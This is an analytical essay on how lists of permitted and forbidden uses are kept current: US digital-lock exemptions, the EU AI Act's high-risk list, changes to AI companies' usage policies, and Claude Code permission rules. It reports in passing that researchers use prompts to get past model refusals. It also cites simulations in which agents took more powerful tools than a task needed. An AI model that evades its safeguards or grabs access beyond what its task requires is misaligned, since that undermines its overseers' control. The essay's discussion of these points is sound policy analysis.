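Because the test looks three years ahead, people can petition for a use that has barely begun. They can also petition before their evidence is ready. In the current rulemaking, supporters must present their whole case by 7 December 2026, 105 days after the deadline for petitions. The Office accepts no new evidence from the third round of comments onwards. Any exemption it grants will last until October 2030, when the evidence behind it will be almost four years old.

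Even so, the list has grown from two exemptions in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024. In the ninth proceeding, the Register supported at least part of the request for four of the seven new classes. One petition sought the right to repair the software of commercial and industrial equipment generally. She recommended an exemption only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, so owners of the other equipment must wait for a later round and present evidence about their type of machine.

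### A refusal that worked as a ruling

Jonathan Weiss made the request about AI research that the Office turned down in 2024. He wanted researchers to be allowed to bypass the access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, and two policy groups asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover other harmful outputs. Supporters came to call the whole field AI trustworthiness research.

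The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such work, and NTIA supported enabling it. The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover disc players with AI components. Some opponents also argued that AI was too new for an exemption. Because exemptions are reviewed every three years, a keeper of the list who accepts that argument delays the question until the next review.

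The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but she recommended refusal because section 1201 was not what stood in its way, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains. The researchers had pointed to several barriers:

- **Accounts.** AI companies suspend people who break their terms, and some researchers then open new accounts. Most courts that have considered the point hold that logging in with valid credentials doesn't count as breaking a lock, even without permission.
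- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers got round them partly by spacing out their requests, which the Register thought closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- **Safeguards in the model.** Researchers write prompts that get past a model's refusals. The Register found too little evidence that this gave them access to a copyrighted work they could not otherwise reach.

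An exemption would also have left the companies free to close researchers' accounts. Evidence the researchers cited suggested that fear of this influenced which models people tested. One paper reported that independent testing concentrated on Meta's models, because anyone could download and test them without risking an account.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the reasoning behind the refusal because it clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That is probably right, though the Register had little evidence before her and left open the possibility of a different answer if better evidence emerged. In effect, she interpreted the existing text instead of amending it, and the researchers waited 14 months to learn that they had probably never needed permission. The keeper of a list could answer such questions by letter within weeks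 if it had a procedure for doing so.

### When permissions expire

Since 2018 the Office has used a simplified procedure to renew exemptions that are about to lapse. A petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption and swears that nothing important has changed. The Office then relies on the old evidence unless it receives "meaningful opposition", that is, new facts or law that make that evidence unreliable.

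This spares users from proving the same case every three years, but it can become a formality. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that petitioners for an e-book exemption filed much the same statement in two consecutive proceedings, saying that a Professor Buster was still working on her series. It suggested that next time they report progress or name someone else who had used the exemption.

An exemption can also lapse because nobody petitions to renew it. This happened in 2023 to one that allowed people with physical disabilities to play video games using alternative controls or software. Without a petition, the Register could not recommend renewal, whatever the exemption's merits. If one in 25 exemptions lapsed this way in each round, any given exemption would have nearly a one-in-five chance of lapsing within five rounds.

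In the current proceeding, the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. The exemption in doubt lets hospitals and independent technicians access medical device software to make repairs. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that opponents included the manufacturer Philips and the trade association AdvaMed, which submitted sworn statements from device executives. AdvaMed argued that the software for servicing a machine and the software for treating patients are separate works with separate locks, and that manufacturers sell access to the servicing software separately.

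Eight weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had treated such repairs as fair use and rejected two industry groups' challenge to the exemption, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The exemption remains in force until October 2027, but to keep it after that, the technicians now have to build a new record in another full proceeding. AdvaMed's point about separate software may prove correct, and the keeper of a list should be able to respond to new facts. Still, an expiry date gives a well-funded opponent a new chance every three years to block the use until the following round.

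The Office has grouped the petitions for new or wider exemptions, along with the disputed renewal, into ten classes, including captioning, disc playback and the removal of software that tracks what people watch on smart TVs. Opponents have until 22 February 2027 to comment and supporters until 22 March to reply, and hearings will follow in the spring. According to Gayed, the Office also confirmed that nonprofit academic researchers may break locks to compile training data for AI models under an exemption for text and data mining. The Office has thus applied an old entry to another new use without changing the text.

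### How the EU can add a high-risk use

The EU's AI Act has the opposite default. It bans a few practices outright and imposes heavy duties on the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. A company that sells a system for a listed use has to manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements. Most unlisted uses carry none of these duties, so the main danger is that the list will miss a risky use nobody foresaw.

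Annex III has eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, with specific uses under each. It covers setting prices for life and health insurance, for example, but not for home insurance.

The European Commission can add a use by delegated act, a binding change made under a power the legislature has given it. Under Article 7, the use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission consults national experts and then adopts the text. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so would not lower the overall level of protection.

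The Commission could probably add home insurance to the list this way, because one area covers access to essential private services, but it would first have to show that the risk was comparable. A chatbot that acts as a companion to lonely teenagers fits none of the areas, so the Commission could not list it without new legislation, however harmful it turned out to be.

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of uses needs amending, but to report on the areas themselves only by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. If the Commission acted only after its yearly reviews, and took nine months to draft a delegated act and get it past the objection period, the average lag would be 15 months: six waiting for the review and nine for the act. A new area would wait an average of two years for a review, before anyone had proposed a law to add it.

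These reviews are the minimum required. The Commission can use its delegated power or propose legislation at any time, so the formula gives the lag for a keeper who acts only when the timetable requires it.

The Commission's delegated power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this. The entries have no expiry date, so a use stays listed even if nobody thinks about it.

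### A draft built on uses meets general-purpose models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by level of risk, based mainly on the purpose the provider intended. This suited a program for ranking job applicants but not a large language model, which can rank applicants, write poems and price insurance even if its developer intended none of these uses.

Adding an entry to the list would not have solved the problem. An entry for any model that could be used for hiring would have included every capable language model, even one used only to write poems. If the entry had covered only systems sold for hiring, the developer of the underlying model would have had no obligations, while a small recruitment firm that built on the model would have had to document training data it had never seen.

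Legislators instead added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers of these models must prepare technical documentation and give companies that build on the models the information they need. They have further duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act.

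The legislators could fix this because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the first draft. If the Act had already been in force, the Commission's power to add uses within existing areas would not have helped, because the problem was that the Act sorted AI by its uses.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

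The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 19 November 2025, began the first major revision of the AI Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The process took 250 days, much less time than the US Copyright Office needs for a round of digital-lock exemptions.

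The legislators also had a deadline, because the duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August. The amendments came six days before that date and, according to the National Law Review, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The list will have been law for 40 months before its main duties apply to anyone.

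Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too strict, and argues that postponing them does not make them any lighter. The delay is also a problem for people who support the requirements, since a rejected job applicant has to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

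Legislators acted faster against a new harm. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendments add two prohibited practices, effective 2 December 2026. They concern AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal contained no such ban. Legislators added it after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban's start date is about eleven months after the scandal, and legislators saved time by adding the ban to a bill already under consideration.

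The Act's list of high-risk uses, by contrast, seems unchanged since 2024. The National Law Review calls the July text the Act's first substantive amendment, which implies that the Commission had added no uses by delegated act before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions no new high-risk uses. It lists the main changes as later deadlines, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a bigger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office.

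This is weak evidence against delegated powers, because the duties had not started. The Commission had no experience of how well the entries worked, and a new entry would not have protected anyone yet. Even the guidance on reading the existing entries was late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft when the amendments appeared, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

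### Cycles, triggers, delegated powers and expiry dates

Both lists combine several ways of deciding when to amend. An event trigger, such as the insurer's rule about thirteen harmless exceptions, requires the list's keeper to reconsider as soon as a set condition is met.

| Mechanism | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Slow, T/2 + P on average | High, since everyone knows the dates | Moderate: arguments are public, but organised groups rarely miss a deadline |
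| Event trigger | P from the day of the trigger | Good if the trigger is a number | Good for a count, poor for a scandal |
| Delegated power | Potentially a few months | Low, since the keeper chooses when to act | Mixed: fewer people to persuade, but legislators can object |
| Expiry date | Removes entries on time but adds none | The date is certain, the outcome is not | Poor where one side benefits from silence |

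A trigger removes the T/2 term from the formula, which is why it suits fast-moving technology. A trigger based on the number of exceptions can prompt amendments for both harmless and harmful uses, but one based on public outrage works only for harm. The victims of Grok's images had a strong case and press attention, whereas people don't protest when a clerk still has to type policy numbers by hand. A list keeper who relies on outrage will therefore keep adding prohibitions and seldom remove any.

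Lobbyists can also try to influence the trigger. A company that wants to avoid a new entry may argue for a higher threshold years in advance, when few people are paying attention. A delegated power gives it another chance, because it needs to persuade only the officials who draft the act. The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it, and they have no act to block if the officials never propose one.

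An expiry date favours whoever prefers the default rule, because the default applies again unless someone renews the entry. On a permission list, this helps people who want the use forbidden, as the disabled players discovered. When an entry on a restriction list expires, the use becomes allowed, as happened with America's export control on software for analysing satellite images.

Expiry dates therefore suit emergency restrictions, which officials write in a hurry and may forget to lift. They suit ordinary permissions badly, because a business or a hospital's repair service may have come to depend on the permission. The list's keeper could instead set a date to review each permission and leave it in force until somebody decides to remove it. Obsolete permissions will pile up if the reviews never happen, so automatic expiry is still worth having for permissions that could allow serious harm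 once outdated.

The insurer can act faster than either legislature because its committee is small. If the committee met every three months and took one month to decide, the average lag would be 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 months. The thirteen-exception rule would still make sure that someone put the use on the agenda.

### Does procedure itself cause the delay?

Reviews, triggers and public reasons all take work, and a list's keeper who must follow too many procedures may amend it less often. Thomas McGarity, an American law professor, made this argument about federal agencies in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He observed that courts were examining new rules more closely, while Congress and the White House were demanding more analysis of their costs and effects. Agencies responded by writing longer justifications, avoiding new rules and leaving old ones alone, since revising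 a rule meant repeating the whole process. They also relied more on informal tools such as guidance and policy statements. McGarity wanted judges to review rules the way a professor grades a pass-fail course, rejecting only those that were clearly inadequate.

His account fits some of what has happened with AI. The Commerce Department issued its letter about Anthropic's models quickly because it avoided the formal procedure for unlisted items, which is also part of the reason the letter was much too broad.

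Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee questioned how general the problem was in 2012, when they tested McGarity's thesis on rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found that the department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly, as procedures multiplied. Richard Pierce replied that most rules are minor and never face the heaviest requirements, so a count of all rules hides the delay to the few that matter most. Both findings can be right, because procedure may do little harm to routine amendments but a lot to contested ones. Counts of issued rules also leave out the rules that agencies never attempted.

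Procedure also helps officials catch mistakes, as when public comments exposed problems in America's draft controls on intrusion software. Without the comment period, officials would have finished some months sooner but put a bad entry on the list.

It makes sense, then, to keep the full procedure for disputed amendments and shorten it for the rest. The Copyright Office already does this for renewals, but a new use that nobody opposes still goes through every stage. In the current round, the Office will know by 22 February 2027 which new classes have met no opposition. If it could exempt those classes a month later, the exemptions would start about seven months sooner. Because the statute provides for exemptions in three-year blocks, Congress might have to change it first.

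## Rewriting an AI company's usage policy

An AI company can amend its usage policy without holding hearings or asking a legislature, so it can avoid most of the delay built into digital-lock exemptions and the AI Act. Anthropic has put five versions into force since September 2023, and OpenAI has put four into force since January 2024. But the same freedom lets a company drop a restriction that protected outsiders and call the change a clarification. Somebody must compare the old text with the new to find out whether it has done so.

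Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers. Some used them to keep out competitors or particular industries, and few disclosed how they enforced them. Counts like this help to compare companies at one moment, but they don't show whether a company's rules are getting stricter. Anthropic's policy had 12 sections of universal prohibitions in June 2024, 14 in September 2025 and 15 in November 2026, yet its rules on politics became much looser over that period.

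### How to compare two versions

A comparison takes five steps:

1. Match the clauses by subject, because companies move rules from one heading to another.
2. For each change, think of a use near the boundary and check it against both texts. The change is a widening if only the new text allows the use, a narrowing if only the old text does, and a restatement if both give the same answer.
3. Find the reason the company gave and see whether it fits the change.
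4. Count the days from the first appearance of the capability or misuse to the date the new rule took effect.
5. Check whether an older, more general rule covered the use in the meantime.

The full texts are necessary because announcements leave out some changes. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited using Claude to bet on sports, even where betting is legal. The June 2024 version widened the permitted uses by dropping that rule, but the post announcing it, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), didn't mention betting.

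An announcement can also show that a rule is broader than its purpose. The same post described a new ban on inferring people's emotions as aimed at "use cases like interrogation". The ban had no such limit, so it also covered an app that helps nurses notice distress in patients who cannot speak. Anthropic later exempted medical and safety uses.

The dates on archived policies also need checking. Anthropic's archive holds two different texts headed 6 June 2024. One has an extra paragraph that lets the company agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, the kind of arrangement it later disputed with the Pentagon. That text is probably the version of 26 June 2024, which *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists in its version history.

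The table sorts the main changes between Anthropic's June 2024 and November 2026 versions.

| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | General bans on unauthorised access and malware | Separate, detailed section | Detailed section that exempts authorised testing | Mostly restated |
| Politics | No campaigning or lobbying | No deception, disruption or voter targeting | No deception or disruption | Widened |
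| Deceptive campaigns | Rules in several sections | Rules in several sections | One new section | Mostly restated |
| High-risk uses | Seven categories | Seven categories, for consumer-facing output | Eleven areas, with exclusions | Mixed |
| Machines that could injure people | No specific rule | No specific rule | Human control and safety limits | Narrowed |
| Cruelty to models | No rule | No rule | Ban in extreme cases | Narrowed |

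### What the older bans did about AI agents

How much harm the 328-day wait for rules on computer use could have done depends on what the old policy already covered. Anthropic had prohibited malware and unauthorised access to computers since 15 September 2023, 403 days before it released computer use. Anyone who used Claude to break into a stranger's email account in November 2024 would therefore have violated the policy. For hacking, Anthropic took 328 days to spell out how an existing rule applied to a new tool.

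The September 2025 version named specific activities, such as creating tools for flooding a website with traffic. Anthropic also published a help article, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, with examples of misuse by agents, such as reporting people or content in bulk through a platform's abuse-reporting system. The June 2024 text banned coordinated harassment, which would cover a campaign of false reports against one person. It was less clear about a shop whose agent files a thousand reports against competitors' listings, so the example was useful there.

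The old wording was harder on people who defend computer systems. It prohibited using Claude to "compromise security", even for testers who had the owner's permission. Anthropic seems to have allowed such testing in practice, since it wrote in August 2025 that it would "continue to support" it, but a cautious bank could not have learned this from the policy. The current text exempts authorised testing and approved bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The delay in changing the wording may therefore have done more harm by discouraging useful tests than by failing to forbid attacks.

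Since November 2026 the policy has also made anyone who builds or deploys an agent responsible for what it does through browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that customers cannot excuse themselves by saying the agent acted on its own. If an insurer's agent emails one claimant's file to another, the insurer is responsible.

### Elections: from banning campaigns to banning deception

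Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) predicted uses of AI "that were not anticipated by their own developers". The June 2024 policy dealt with that uncertainty by prohibiting nearly all political uses. Users could not promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or lobby officials. Read literally, the rule stopped a parent from using Claude to write to the town council in favour of a pedestrian crossing.

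Users told Anthropic that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The September 2025 version replaced it with prohibitions on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. By then the parent had waited 466 days, although no law or outside body had prevented Anthropic from changing the policy sooner.

In November 2026 Anthropic also dropped its rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign can now use Claude to write a different truthful message for each voter, if it follows the privacy rules and doesn't hide the origin of automated messages. In the press, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) described the changes as a tightening ahead of the US midterm elections, while Rijo reported the end of a ban. On targeting, the texts support Rijo.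 The new rules also took effect nine days after the midterms, which were held on 3 November.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some evidence for preferring narrow rules. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. A ban on the whole subject would mostly have caught harmless conversations. These shares don't measure harm, though, since one person running a thousand fake accounts can do more of it than many people who ask a forbidden question.

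OpenAI has kept a broader ban. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit customers from producing individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can now take that work to Anthropic, so OpenAI's rule protects voters less than it did when both companies refused.

### A new section for old rules on deception

The November 2026 policy has a new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts, hidden sponsors and networks of websites falsely presented as independent. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited this activity under rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

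Most of the new section prohibits things the old policy already prohibited. For example, a hotel was not allowed to use Claude to write fake guest reviews in June 2024, and it still isn't. Suppose instead that a mattress company creates 20 apparently unrelated review sites so that chatbots that search the web will recommend its mattresses. The new section explicitly prohibits this. The old bans on fake personas and misleading media probably did too, but somebody would have had to argue that they applied. If the old bans are read broadly, the change only restates them, though on a strict reading it slightly narrows what the policy permits.

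Anthropic wrote the section after disrupting influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026, so the explicit rule came roughly three to eleven months after the misuse. The consolidation is incomplete because the disinformation section still has its own ban on fake personas. If Anthropic amends one version of that ban and forgets the other, customers will have two different rules on fake personas.

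### High-risk decisions and their exclusions

Anthropic allows some sensitive uses only if a qualified person reviews the result and the person affected knows that AI was involved. The June 2024 list of these uses had seven broad categories, such as "Healthcare" and "Insurance". In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the conditions applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. The November 2026 list has eleven areas and names particular decisions in each. Under employment, for example, it includes setting a worker's shifts. A supermarket might not have realised that the old phrase "other employment determinations" covered its weekly rota, but the new entry makes this clear.

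In 2024, Anthropic's list of high-risk uses also included automatically generated content for publication. Anthropic has since removed that category, so a newspaper can publish match reports by Claude without meeting the two conditions.

The most useful additions are the exclusions, which exempt general information, internal summaries, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made from the conditions. Anthropic calls these examples "non-exhaustive", so a harmless task that nobody thought of can still be excluded. The conditions do not apply to the clerks' work because copying policy numbers does not involve making a decision about anyone.

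One exclusion lets the insurer have the model pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a partial payment. If the model pays a claim it should have refused, the insurer bears the loss and can correct its own procedures, whereas a wrongful refusal harms a policyholder who may not know how to object. The exclusion therefore removes a delay from full payments without increasing the risk of wrongful refusals.

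### Robots and cruelty to models

The controls on machines are new duties that apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for instance by crashing a vehicle, crushing a hand or giving a patient the wrong dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.

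A third requirement is that the equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force, temperature and the like, independently of the model. This handles unforeseen uses better than a list of forbidden commands. If a warehouse arm cannot move fast enough to injure anyone, nobody has to predict every dangerous instruction Claude might give it. Anthropic also defined the categories by what a machine can do to people, so a new type of robot does not need a new entry. The lag is hard to measure for these rules because developers connected models to machines gradually, with no single launch date.

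The ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude has a clearer starting point. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, as part of its work on whether models have welfare to protect. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that Anthropic will enforce the new rule with the same tool. The tool came about fifteen months before the rule. The June 2024 policy prohibited humiliating or bullying "individuals", and few readers would have taken that to include a model.

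"Sustained" and "needless" require judgment, so this entry is really a standard. Anthropic limits it to extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The research exemption matters for safety because researchers sometimes have to put a model under pressure to find out how it behaves.

### How OpenAI removed "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still mentioned weapons.

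OpenAI said it revised the policy to make it clearer. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell reporters whether the ban on harming others generally ruled out military use, according to The Decoder. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the new wording vague. The revision has not made the policy clearer if OpenAI can't or won't explain how the ban applies to military use, the most obvious case.

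OpenAI later gave a better reason for the change. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the word "military" allowed such projects. DARPA had announced a contest for these tools, with OpenAI's support, on 9 August 2023, but OpenAI did not amend the policy until 154 days later.

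The old ban arguably never covered repairing software for DARPA. The policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and repairing software carries little such risk. OpenAI could have resolved the doubt by publishing that interpretation or adding an exception for cyber defence. Instead, it widened the policy by deleting the words, which also opened the way to military uses unrelated to repairing software.

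OpenAI's later revisions are harder to follow from its own descriptions. Its changelog mentions clarified prohibitions under applicable laws for January 2025 and "a universal set of policies" across its products for October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that the October revision mostly changed the wording, although some lawyers had read it as a new ban on legal advice. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts.

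OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) is somewhat more informative, because the heading of each of its four changes at least names the subject. One change requires approval for services that pass users through to OpenAI's models, such as model routers, which send each request to one of several models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that apps that only use a model for their own features do not need this approval. Model routers had been on the market since at least 2023, about three years before this requirement. OpenAI said it wanted consistent safeguards wherever people reach its models.

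### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's best-known commitment covered its own conduct, not its customers'. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that list on 4 February 2025.

In a post published that day, two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they argued democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but names no application it will refuse. The change widened the uses Google allowed, and Google didn't present it as a clarification. Fourteen months later, according to press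 reports, Google accepted the Pentagon's terms on lawful use.

Google's smaller revision in December 2024 looks more like the disputes over Anthropic and OpenAI. Its policy for users of its generative AI had seemed to prohibit automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing. The new text allowed them under human supervision. Google told TechCrunch that the supervision requirement had always applied. That may have been how the company understood its policy, but a customer who followed the published text would have given up a use that Google was willing to allow.

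### Clarification, or a looser rule?

Critics of these policies argue that the same company writes the rule, interprets it, enforces it and decides what to call a change. Anthropic's treatment of police work supports them. In June 2024 its policy was a list of permitted uses, prohibiting all official law enforcement use except back-office work and certain kinds of analysis, such as finding missing persons. The November 2026 text instead lists forbidden uses, such as recommending whom to arrest, and forbids any police use that impairs civil liberties. It doesn't forbid a police force from making a road-safety quiz for schools, which neither of the old exceptions clearly covered.

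Anthropic began this rewrite in 2025 and stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may be true of the uses its staff had in mind, but replacing a list of permitted uses with a list of restrictions changes every use that nobody had in mind from prohibited to allowed. The change is probably an improvement, since few people would object to the quiz.

Even a rewrite that only restates an existing rule can affect customers. Cornelißen observes that once a rule is explicit, a client or a company's own lawyers can hold the company to it. The November 2026 ban on tracking people without consent explicitly covers analysis of data collected earlier. Clients of a firm that sells software for searching employees' old messages can now quote this rule to the firm, which may have ignored the vaguer version.

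The companies' best reply is that they can revise their policies quickly and without anyone else's approval, which keeps the policies from becoming rigid. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company regularly updates its usage policy as it learns how people use its models. If Anthropic had needed an outside body's approval to lift the ban on political writing, the parent with the letter might have waited as long as applicants for a digital-lock exemption, who wait 32 months on average.

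This argument is sound for uses that nobody foresaw, but it does not justify every loosening, because everyone who wrote the old bans knew about armies and weapons. When a company relaxes such a rule, it should be able to name the new use or fact that prompted the change. OpenAI could eventually name a new use, although it deleted more than that use required. Google cited international competition, which is a reason to want military business but not evidence that Google had misjudged a new technology in its old pledge.

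A modest safeguard, such as a comment period, would not have to slow policy changes much. Anthropic could have relaxed its political ban at any time, but took 466 days to do so. Most of that time evidently went into noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A 30-day comment period at the end would have lengthened the process by about 6%.

### Notice periods, archives and changelogs

Companies have adopted some safeguards voluntarily. Notice is the easiest to measure.

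| Revision | Announced | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | None found before it took effect | 10 January 2024 | None known |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | 10 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 27 days |
| Google's AI principles | 4 February 2025 | 4 February 2025 | None |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 15 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 31 days |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | By 3 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | At least 26 days |
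| Anthropic, November 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 35 days |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 30 days |

The two revisions without known notice removed limits on military work. Notice mainly helps customers, who need time to change their products when a rule permits less. Anthropic offers to email them when its policy changes. When a rule permits more, it affects other people, such as voters whom a campaign wants to target, and they aren't emailed about the change.

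Anthropic and OpenAI both link each new policy to the previous version, so readers can compare them. An archive can still mislead, as the two Anthropic texts with the same date show, so independent copies are worth keeping. Outside trackers such as ConductAtlas save versions as they appear.

Changelogs and stated reasons can leave out important changes. In a copy of OpenAI's changelog kept by Practice Source, the entry for January 2024 refers to making the policies "clearer" but does not indicate that OpenAI had removed a ban on military use. Longer announcements can also be incomplete. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, a news article from August 2025, pointed out that Anthropic's summary did not highlight its expanded wording on weapons. That change made the rules stricter, so companies' omissions are not limited to changes that might embarrass them.

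No safeguard in use gives outsiders a say. A company could improve on this with little effort by publishing a marked-up text with each revision, labelling every change as a widening, narrowing or restatement of what is permitted, and giving an example of a use whose status has changed or stayed the same. For a restatement, it could also describe a past decision that already applied the rule as now worded. It could allow 60 days for comment before a widening that exposes third parties to harm takes effect, but apply an urgent new prohibition at once.

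Customers can do part of this work themselves. The insurer's compliance officer could keep a list of twenty uses that matter to her firm and spend an afternoon checking them against each new version of the policy. In the November 2026 version, she would find that the model may now pay a claim in full without a colleague's review, which the June 2024 version did not allow.

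## Keeping permission lists for AI agents current

The insurer's compliance officer checks a usage policy a few times a year, but a programmer at the same firm may change an AI agent's permission list several times in one afternoon. Without asking, the agent may run the commands, change the files, and use the websites and accounts named on this list. Anthropic's usage policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do, but the permission list determines whether a particular command runs.

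### From a prompt to a saved rule

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Suppose the programmer asks it to fix how the claims system calculates dates. The agent edits the code and then proposes `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks each command first against deny rules, which block it, then against ask rules, which bring up a prompt, and finally against allow rules, which let it run. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. Some commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt. `npm test` isn't one of these and no rule mentions it yet, so in manual mode the programmer gets a prompt. This is a mild fail-safe default, because the unlisted command waits for a person's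 approval. In a stricter mode, Claude Code would refuse it.

The programmer can refuse, approve the command once, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the last choice approves npm test with any options. Claude Code saves this choice as an allow rule in a settings file and applies the rule to every later session in that project.

At the insurer, an exception for the claims offices reached the committee only after thirteen clean trials. In Claude Code, a programmer can add an exception to the list with one keypress, which cuts the amendment lag to seconds but also removes the review. If the programmer approves several commands chained together, Claude Code may save up to five rules at once. Someone who saves two rules a week has about a hundred after a year, and probably nobody has read them together, though each made sense when it was saved.

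### How a rule for tests came to cover deletion

Suppose the team then starts running its tools through Devbox, which gives every programmer the same versions. The command for the tests becomes `devbox run npm test`. The saved rule starts with `npm test`, so it no longer matches. The programmer leaves the agent working overnight and finds in the morning that it stopped at ten past six, waiting for permission to run the same tests as the day before. The list is out of date, although only the wording of a command changed.

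To avoid losing another night, she adds the rule `devbox run *`, thinking only about tests. Devbox runs whatever command follows those words, so the rule also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an instruction to delete the current folder and everything in it. Anthropic uses this command in its documentation to warn against such rules, and recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. But people write the broad rule because the narrow one will stop the agent again when the team adopts its next tool.

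Broad rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only those with rules, about 24% of all active users had a rule that allowed almost any command.

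Agents are also likely to use the extra access that a broad rule gives them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes simulations in which agents chose more powerful tools even when less powerful ones would have done the job. The programmer could keep her broad rule and add deny rules for deletion and other dangers, but that would turn this part of her list into a restriction list, which stops only the dangers she has thought of.

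### How closely people read the prompts

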